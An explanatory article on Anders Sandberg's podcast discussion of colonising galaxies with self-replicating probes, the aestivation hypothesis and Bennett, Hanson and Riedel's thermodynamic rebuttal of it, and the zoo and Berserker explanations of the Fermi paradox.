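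Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with electromagnets, give the probes their speed, so they carry fuel only for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\left(\frac{v_e}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here Δv is the change in speed, v_e is the effective exhaust speed, m_0 is the probe's mass before braking and m_1 is its mass afterwards. With a fusion rocket, v_e is 8.43% of the speed of light. To stop from 80% of light speed, the probe must be about 450,000 times as heavy as the replicator before braking, or nearly 14 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 15 tonnes.

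At 80% of light speed, 762 million galaxies are within reach. Two probes for each makes 1.52 billion, and their total kinetic energy is

$$E = 1.52\times10^{9}\,(\gamma-1)\,mc^2 \approx 1.37\times10^{30}\ \text{joules}$$

where m is 15,000 kg and γ, the relativistic factor at this speed, is 5/3. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second. The collectors turn a third of that into usable energy and the launchers lose half of the rest, so the launches use six hours of the Sun's entire output. The six hours are a measure of energy rather than a timetable, since keeping to them would mean launching 70,000 probes per second.

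| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies their weakest assumptions. Small changes in efficiency matter a lot because the mass grows exponentially. With a 10% lower exhaust speed, the fusion probe would have to be about four times as heavy.

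At these speeds, a speck of dust too small to see hits like a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy at 99% of light speed so that one is likely to survive. If there were ten times as much dust, their formula would require hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the most distant galaxies at that speed, but no more than about a thousand at 80% of light speed. They also assume that a probe can fold up to a front of one square centimetre. A 15-tonne probe with a front that small would be about 150 kilometres long if it were as dense as water. A realistic fusion probe would need a shield, which they mention but leave out of the calculation.

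Toby Ord later worked out the limits of expansion in more detail in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). He calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same limit as a redshift of about 1.8 and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. These figures assume that dark energy keeps accelerating the expansion of space, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on this.

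Probes that coast through expanding space lose speed relative to the galaxies they pass. Armstrong and Sandberg's distances allow for this, but Ord adds that probes could stop on the way and relaunch. At half the speed of light, this would let them travel about 8 billion light years instead of 4 billion and reach roughly eight times as many galaxies. At 99% of the speed of light, relaunching would nearly double the number of galaxies they could reach.

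If expansion is this easy for humans, it should have been easy for other civilisations. Even at half the speed of light, probes launched two billion years ago from any of 2.57 million galaxies could have reached us by now. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in 2013 that this makes the Fermi paradox worse. It also makes a late filter less plausible, because almost every civilisation would have to go extinct between developing its first dangerous technologies and launching its first probes. They think this period could be as short as a few decades, although dismantling Mercury more slowly would lengthen it.

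### Before the first launch

Sandberg sees the size of this possible future as a reason to protect it, and he puts reducing existential risk first. If humans are alone, no one else will use those billions of galaxies. In Hanson and colleagues' model, other civilisations would eventually take them, so human extinction would not leave the universe empty.

Settling the universe need not be rushed. By Ord's calculation, each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of what we could affect. A million-year delay would lose 0.02% and a billion-year delay about 20%. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than one in five billion.

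Sandberg would use the time for "differential technology development", developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. His examples are aligning AI's values and learning to control it before it becomes really powerful, and finding a way to undo a gene drive (a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population) before anyone releases one. He prefers this to bans because bans have a poor record, and people resent them but like prizes for making something safer. He thinks someone will eventually build almost any technology that is possible, so it may be easier to influence the order in which technologies arrive than whether they arrive.

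The approach works only if people recognise the danger early enough. Sandberg gives nuclear physics as a counterexample. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity by chance when he left a rock on a photographic plate, and nobody could have warned him where this would lead. By the time Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, it was too late to change the order. Sandberg suggests taking particular care with anything that copies itself, such as viruses and AI, because its effects can spread across the world.

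Sandberg thinks error-correcting codes could keep the programming of self-replicating probes from ever changing, but the cultures of the people who settle with them would change. Today all humans are within a seventh of a second of one another by radio. A probe that travels more than about halfway to the edge of the reachable universe can never send a message home. Sandberg therefore wants humanity to agree on ground rules while everyone still lives in one solar system, such as how to share the universe with any aliens they meet. Ord notes that neighbouring groups of galaxies could still exchange hundreds of messages before they lose contact in about 150 billion years. After that, a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the others.

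The rules would have to prevent what Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. If settlers move from star to star in short hops, the colonies that expand fastest found the most new colonies. After many generations, most settlers would come from cultures that use up everything for the next launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoids this by having only two generations. Probes go directly from the Sun to one star in each galaxy, and their copies go from there to all the other stars. Sandberg estimates that the launches would use up only about one Mercury-sized planet per galaxy. But the plan works only if settlers don't start launching again for their own reasons, and no one on Earth could stop them. Ord's stopovers would make the problem worse because each one adds a generation.

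## Could civilisations exist but stay hidden?

In Wiblin and Harris's episode, Sandberg also describes how advanced civilisations could have spread across space long ago without our noticing, because they are asleep. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some animals do in summer, and the universe is still hot compared with what it will become. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) had already set out this "aestivation hypothesis" in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They argue that a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should gather matter and energy early, then stay inactive until the universe is much colder and the same energy allows much more computing.

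They use computing as a rough measure of almost anything a civilisation might value, since minds, science and art all process information. Sandberg grants that nobody should put off healing the sick because it would be more efficient later. But a mature civilisation that has made itself safe can wait, and if its members can pause their minds, the wait will seem like an instant. He thinks they would miss little, because anyone who has seen a hundred spiral galaxies and a hundred elliptical ones has few surprises left.

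### What it costs to erase a bit

When Wiblin asks why computing should cost less in the cold, Sandberg says the answer is somewhat complicated and names Landauer's principle. The derivation is short. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit might be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The memory has become more orderly. Total disorder, or entropy, cannot fall, so at least k ln 2 of entropy has to go somewhere else (k is Boltzmann's constant). Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T means adding T times as much heat, so the energy needed is at least

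$$E = kT \ln 2$$

The background radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero (3 K). At that temperature, one joule of energy can erase at most 3.5 × 10^22 bits of information.

A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting state. But heat and quantum tunnelling occasionally flip a bit. Correcting the error only moves the disorder into a spare bit, and the computer must eventually erase its spare bits to reuse them. Cold, heavy components make these errors rarer but don't eliminate them.

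As space expands, the background temperature falls exponentially towards a minimum of 2.67 × 10^-30 K. This minimum exists because the accelerating expansion creates a horizon from beyond which no signal will ever arrive, and the horizon emits faint radiation at that temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will reach the minimum in 1.4 trillion years. (Their formula gives closer to one trillion, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) One joule will then erase 3.9 × 10^52 bits, about 10^30 times as many as today. The sleeping civilisations will then have a reason to wake up, since they gain nothing by waiting longer.

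On the podcast, Sandberg says that the Earth's mass, if used in the far future, would allow about as much computing as the whole observable universe would if used now. By the paper's figures, it would allow about a hundred times as much.

No civilisation that computes steadily could gain the full factor of 10^30, because computing heats the computer. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies and uses up its ordinary matter over 10^33 years, before protons might start to decay. It would run at 7.6 × 10^-6 K, where each joule allows about 400,000 times as much computation as at 3 K. A slower civilisation could run at 10^-8 K and gain a factor of 300 million, but its fuel would have to last 5.7 × 10^44 years. To get close to 10^30, it would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after every erasure. If the physics is right, even a factor of 400,000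 would be worth a long sleep.

### The six assumptions

The hypothesis explains the silent sky only if all of the following hold:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some mature civilisations aestivate.
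6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

If either of the first two is false, that alone could explain why we see no one. Sandberg and colleagues find the third and fourth hard to judge. The fifth is too weak by itself because one civilisation that stayed awake and expanded could undermine the explanation, as they acknowledge.

Their solution is that sleepers would leave machines behind to guard their matter. The machines would stop newcomers, and any sleepers who woke early, from using it up. If one old civilisation controlled a large enough region, everyone inside it would see the same quiet sky. This is easier to believe than every civilisation independently choosing to sleep, but the region would have to be enormous, since astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation in other galaxies either.

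### Signs of a sleeping civilisation

A sleeping civilisation would still want to stop nature from wasting its stores, and some of the ways to do this would be visible.

The clearest case is moving galaxies. Cosmic expansion will eventually carry galaxy clusters out of reach of each other, so a civilisation that wanted its parts to stay in contact would have to pull its galaxies together now. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this could increase the mass of a supercluster more than 2,000-fold, if every kind of matter could be used as fuel. Moving the galaxies would turn much of their mass into radiation, which astronomers have not observed.

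A civilisation might also steer galaxies away from collisions, which fling gas and stars into empty space. In the paper, Sandberg and colleagues seem to overestimate how much mass this would take. They say that changing a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres per second would use up 3.5% of its mass even with a perfect engine, but their rocket equation gives about 0.1%. More than 95% of a galaxy is dark matter, so using 3.5% of the total mass would consume nearly all the ordinary matter, and they conclude that a civilisation that valued ordinary matter would let the collisions happen. At 0.1%, it would lose only a few percent of that matter, so it might well steer. The steering would be easy to see, because a galaxy that did this over a billion years would shine hundreds of times as brightly as the Milky Way. We see no such galaxies, which rules out more kinds of sleepers than Sandberg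 and colleagues conclude.

Massive stars provide a weaker test. Stars of more than about 25 solar masses tend to collapse into black holes, which lock up about 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars. A civilisation could prevent this by adding dust to gas clouds so that they cool quickly and break up into smaller stars. Galaxies would then have few bright blue-white stars, but we see plenty. Sandberg tells Wiblin that newer calculations suggest the dust might not be worth the trouble, because much more matter ends up in small, long-lived red stars anyway.

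Sandberg argues that starlight may waste too little energy to be worth stopping, even though it looks like the greatest waste of all. On the podcast he says that about 0.5% of a star's mass-energy becomes light and heat, while the paper gives a figure of about 0.07%. The higher figure is roughly what a star would lose if it fused all its hydrogen, but a star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth. Either loss is small for a civilisation that can turn the remaining mass into energy, though if fusion were its only source, the stars would be burning its main fuel. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says that matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release almost 40% of its mass as energy.

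The tests don't rule out civilisations that care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or ones that spread widely but don't mind losing contact. Sandberg's example of the second kind is a civilisation that wants to turn matter into blissful minds and doesn't care whether one cluster of minds can talk to another. A universe with such sleepers in it would be almost impossible to tell apart from an empty one.

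### Why aliens need not wait

The most serious objection concerns the physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but deny that it gives civilisations a reason to sleep. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1973 how computers can run reversibly, and Sandberg and colleagues rely on that result.

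The scarce resource, according to Bennett and colleagues, is negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy measures how far a system is from maximum disorder. If a system has entropy S and could have at most S_max without any change in its energy, the number of bits it can be used to erase is

$$N = \frac{S_{max} - S}{k \ln 2}$$

One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

An engine that runs on the heat flowing from a block of metal at 300 K to another at 100 K can power a machine that erases bits, and the disorder from those bits can go into the cooler block. If each block needs one joule to warm by one degree, the machine can erase 3 × 10^22 bits by the time both blocks reach 200 K. This number does not depend on the temperature of outer space, so waiting for space to cool would gain nothing. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from maximum disorder, and a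 civilisation could use it in the same way.

Landauer's formula gives the energy required only when the disorder goes into surroundings at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues assume it must go into the background radiation. In effect, they treat a civilisation's fuel as something that can do work but cannot absorb disorder. In a simple model that Bennett and colleagues built with this kind of fuel, a civilisation does benefit from waiting, but real matter can absorb a great deal of disorder.

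Sandberg comes close to this point on the podcast when he mentions that a planet full of particles whose spins all point the same way could erase bits without using energy, as the spins became random. He says such resources don't change the overall picture very much, and the paper adds that making them would presumably take work unless they occur naturally. Bennett and colleagues answer that these resources do occur naturally, in vast amounts, in ordinary things like differences in temperature.

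Waiting would still pay under two conditions. The civilisation must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop any wasteful exchange of heat, and it must have used that matter until it is all in equilibrium. The only difference left to exploit is then between the warm matter and the cooling sky. If the matter has heat capacity C and its absolute temperature is r times that of the sky, the number of bits the civilisation can erase is

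$$N = \frac{C\,(r - 1 - \ln r)}{k \ln 2}$$

Suppose that matter and the sky both start at 3 K and the sky cools to 0.03 K. A civilisation that waits until the end to run its engine can erase about 4,000 times as many bits as one that runs it each time the sky cools by another 1%, because the second civilisation releases its heat when the temperature difference is too small to yield much work.

When the sky is extremely cold, the formula reduces to the matter's stored heat divided by kT ln 2, which is what Sandberg and colleagues would calculate. According to the reply, a civilisation could therefore still collect a large bonus in the far future, but it would not have to be idle until then. Erasing bits today does not reduce the number it can erase later, provided that the heat stays in matter it controls rather than leaking into the sky. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post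 about the reply, Hanson compares this to a savings account with no penalty for early withdrawal. He adds that computers use less negentropy per step when they run slowly, which is a reason to start as soon as possible, and that a civilisation would need to stay fairly active to watch for attackers.

The falling temperature of the sky gives a civilisation another reason to expand. With a little inert matter, it can build a box that traps some background radiation, which gives it one more place to put disorder. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model ignores the finite size of atoms, the limits of insulation and the thinning of the background radiation, so it is unclear whether even the late bonus would survive in a realistic universe. This uncertainty doesn't strengthen the case for sleeping, since it also makes the reward for waiting less certain.

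Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, though he and his co-authors did not endorse the model. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the episode's page saying that a new paper had "strongly disputed" the theory. Sandberg does not seem to have published an answer. In the later interview, recorded in 2023, he discusses his unfinished book *Grand Futures* for more than two hours without mentioning aestivation or the reply. He does say the limit on erasing information (the "Lambda limit" in the transcript) matters a great deal to the book's argument. He also says he is "rather fond of" Hanson's grabby aliens, who are far away rather than asleep.

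In 2018, Sandberg gave the aestivation hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10%, and admitted that he might be generous because he had come up with it. That was already high, since if the six assumptions were independent, each would need a probability of about 68% to give a 10% chance that all six hold. Bennett and colleagues have since removed the main support for the fifth assumption, so the figure should now be much lower.

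### Zoos and guards

The guards make aestivation resemble an older idea, the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens know about us but only watch. Sandberg is interested in what such a zoo would forbid. Guards who were saving matter for the far future should object to anyone who blows up stars or launches replicating probes. He imagines robots in every solar system that explain the rules to a young species once it starts to break them. Humans could test the idea by building a replicating probe, but he warns that the guards might respond with an asteroid instead of a friendly warning.

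Sandberg says the zoo hypothesis is probably not viable. Its usual form requires every civilisation that could reach us to follow the same policy, and one careless visitor would give the others away. A single owner with guards would avoid this problem but, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, would eventually have to either limit our technology or let us in on the arrangement. It would have been simpler to stop intelligent species from evolving at all, and our existence shows that nobody did that here. The silence also doesn't favour a zoo over an empty galaxy, which would be just as silent and requires fewer assumptions.

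### Killer probes

In the Berserker hypothesis, the guards are far more hostile. The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's science fiction novels, in which an alien civilisation built self-replicating killing machines that wiped out their makers and now destroy all the life they can find. Only civilisations that keep quiet would survive. Sandberg and Armstrong analysed the idea with game theory in *Hunters in the dark*, a 2013 poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting. Sandberg gives several arguments against it on the podcast.

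Sandberg's first argument is that killer probes would have to fight one another. If a second civilisation released its own strain, the first would have to destroy it. When he models this as an ecosystem, he finds no stable balance. Each side puts more and more resources into machines for killing the other's machines, leading to a gigantic war that we should be able to see.

Probes that listen for radio must also strike quickly. About a century passed between Heinrich Hertz's first radio waves and regular spaceflight, and Sandberg thinks a fast civilisation could be spread out in space and very hard to wipe out within 100 to 200 years of its first radio signals. The signal must reach the probes and the probes must travel back within that time, so they would have to be waiting within 50 to 100 light years of every planet where intelligence might arise. With probes spaced that closely, rival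 strains would have many chances to meet.

Almost 140 years have passed since Hertz's radio experiments, and nothing has attacked humans. Sandberg counts our survival as evidence against the probes. It is fairly weak evidence against ones that take the full two centuries, but strong evidence against machines like Saberhagen's, which attack life of any kind, because oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for hundreds of millions of years.

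Wiblin asks why anyone would build such things. Sandberg suggests they could be an accident, or the work of a civilisation that thinks life is so bad it should end everywhere. Other civilisations might want to protect an unspoiled universe from industry, or to keep their options open until they decide what to do with it.

The physicist Adrian Kent has defended a milder version, in which evolution favours civilisations that stay inconspicuous. Hanson complained in *On Berserkers* that Kent never argues that any particular scenario of this kind is coherent. Sandberg's arguments imply that the killer-probe scenario needs the same kind of defence, because the probes have to defeat every rival and catch every young civilisation in time while leaving no visible trace.

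Sandberg gives the Berserker hypothesis a probability of "perhaps one percent or less", but he expects advanced civilisations to have similar machines. The best defence against self-replicating attackers is an equally widespread police force of killing machines that can repair and copy themselves. He thinks a support system like this may be the alien artefact we are most likely to find.
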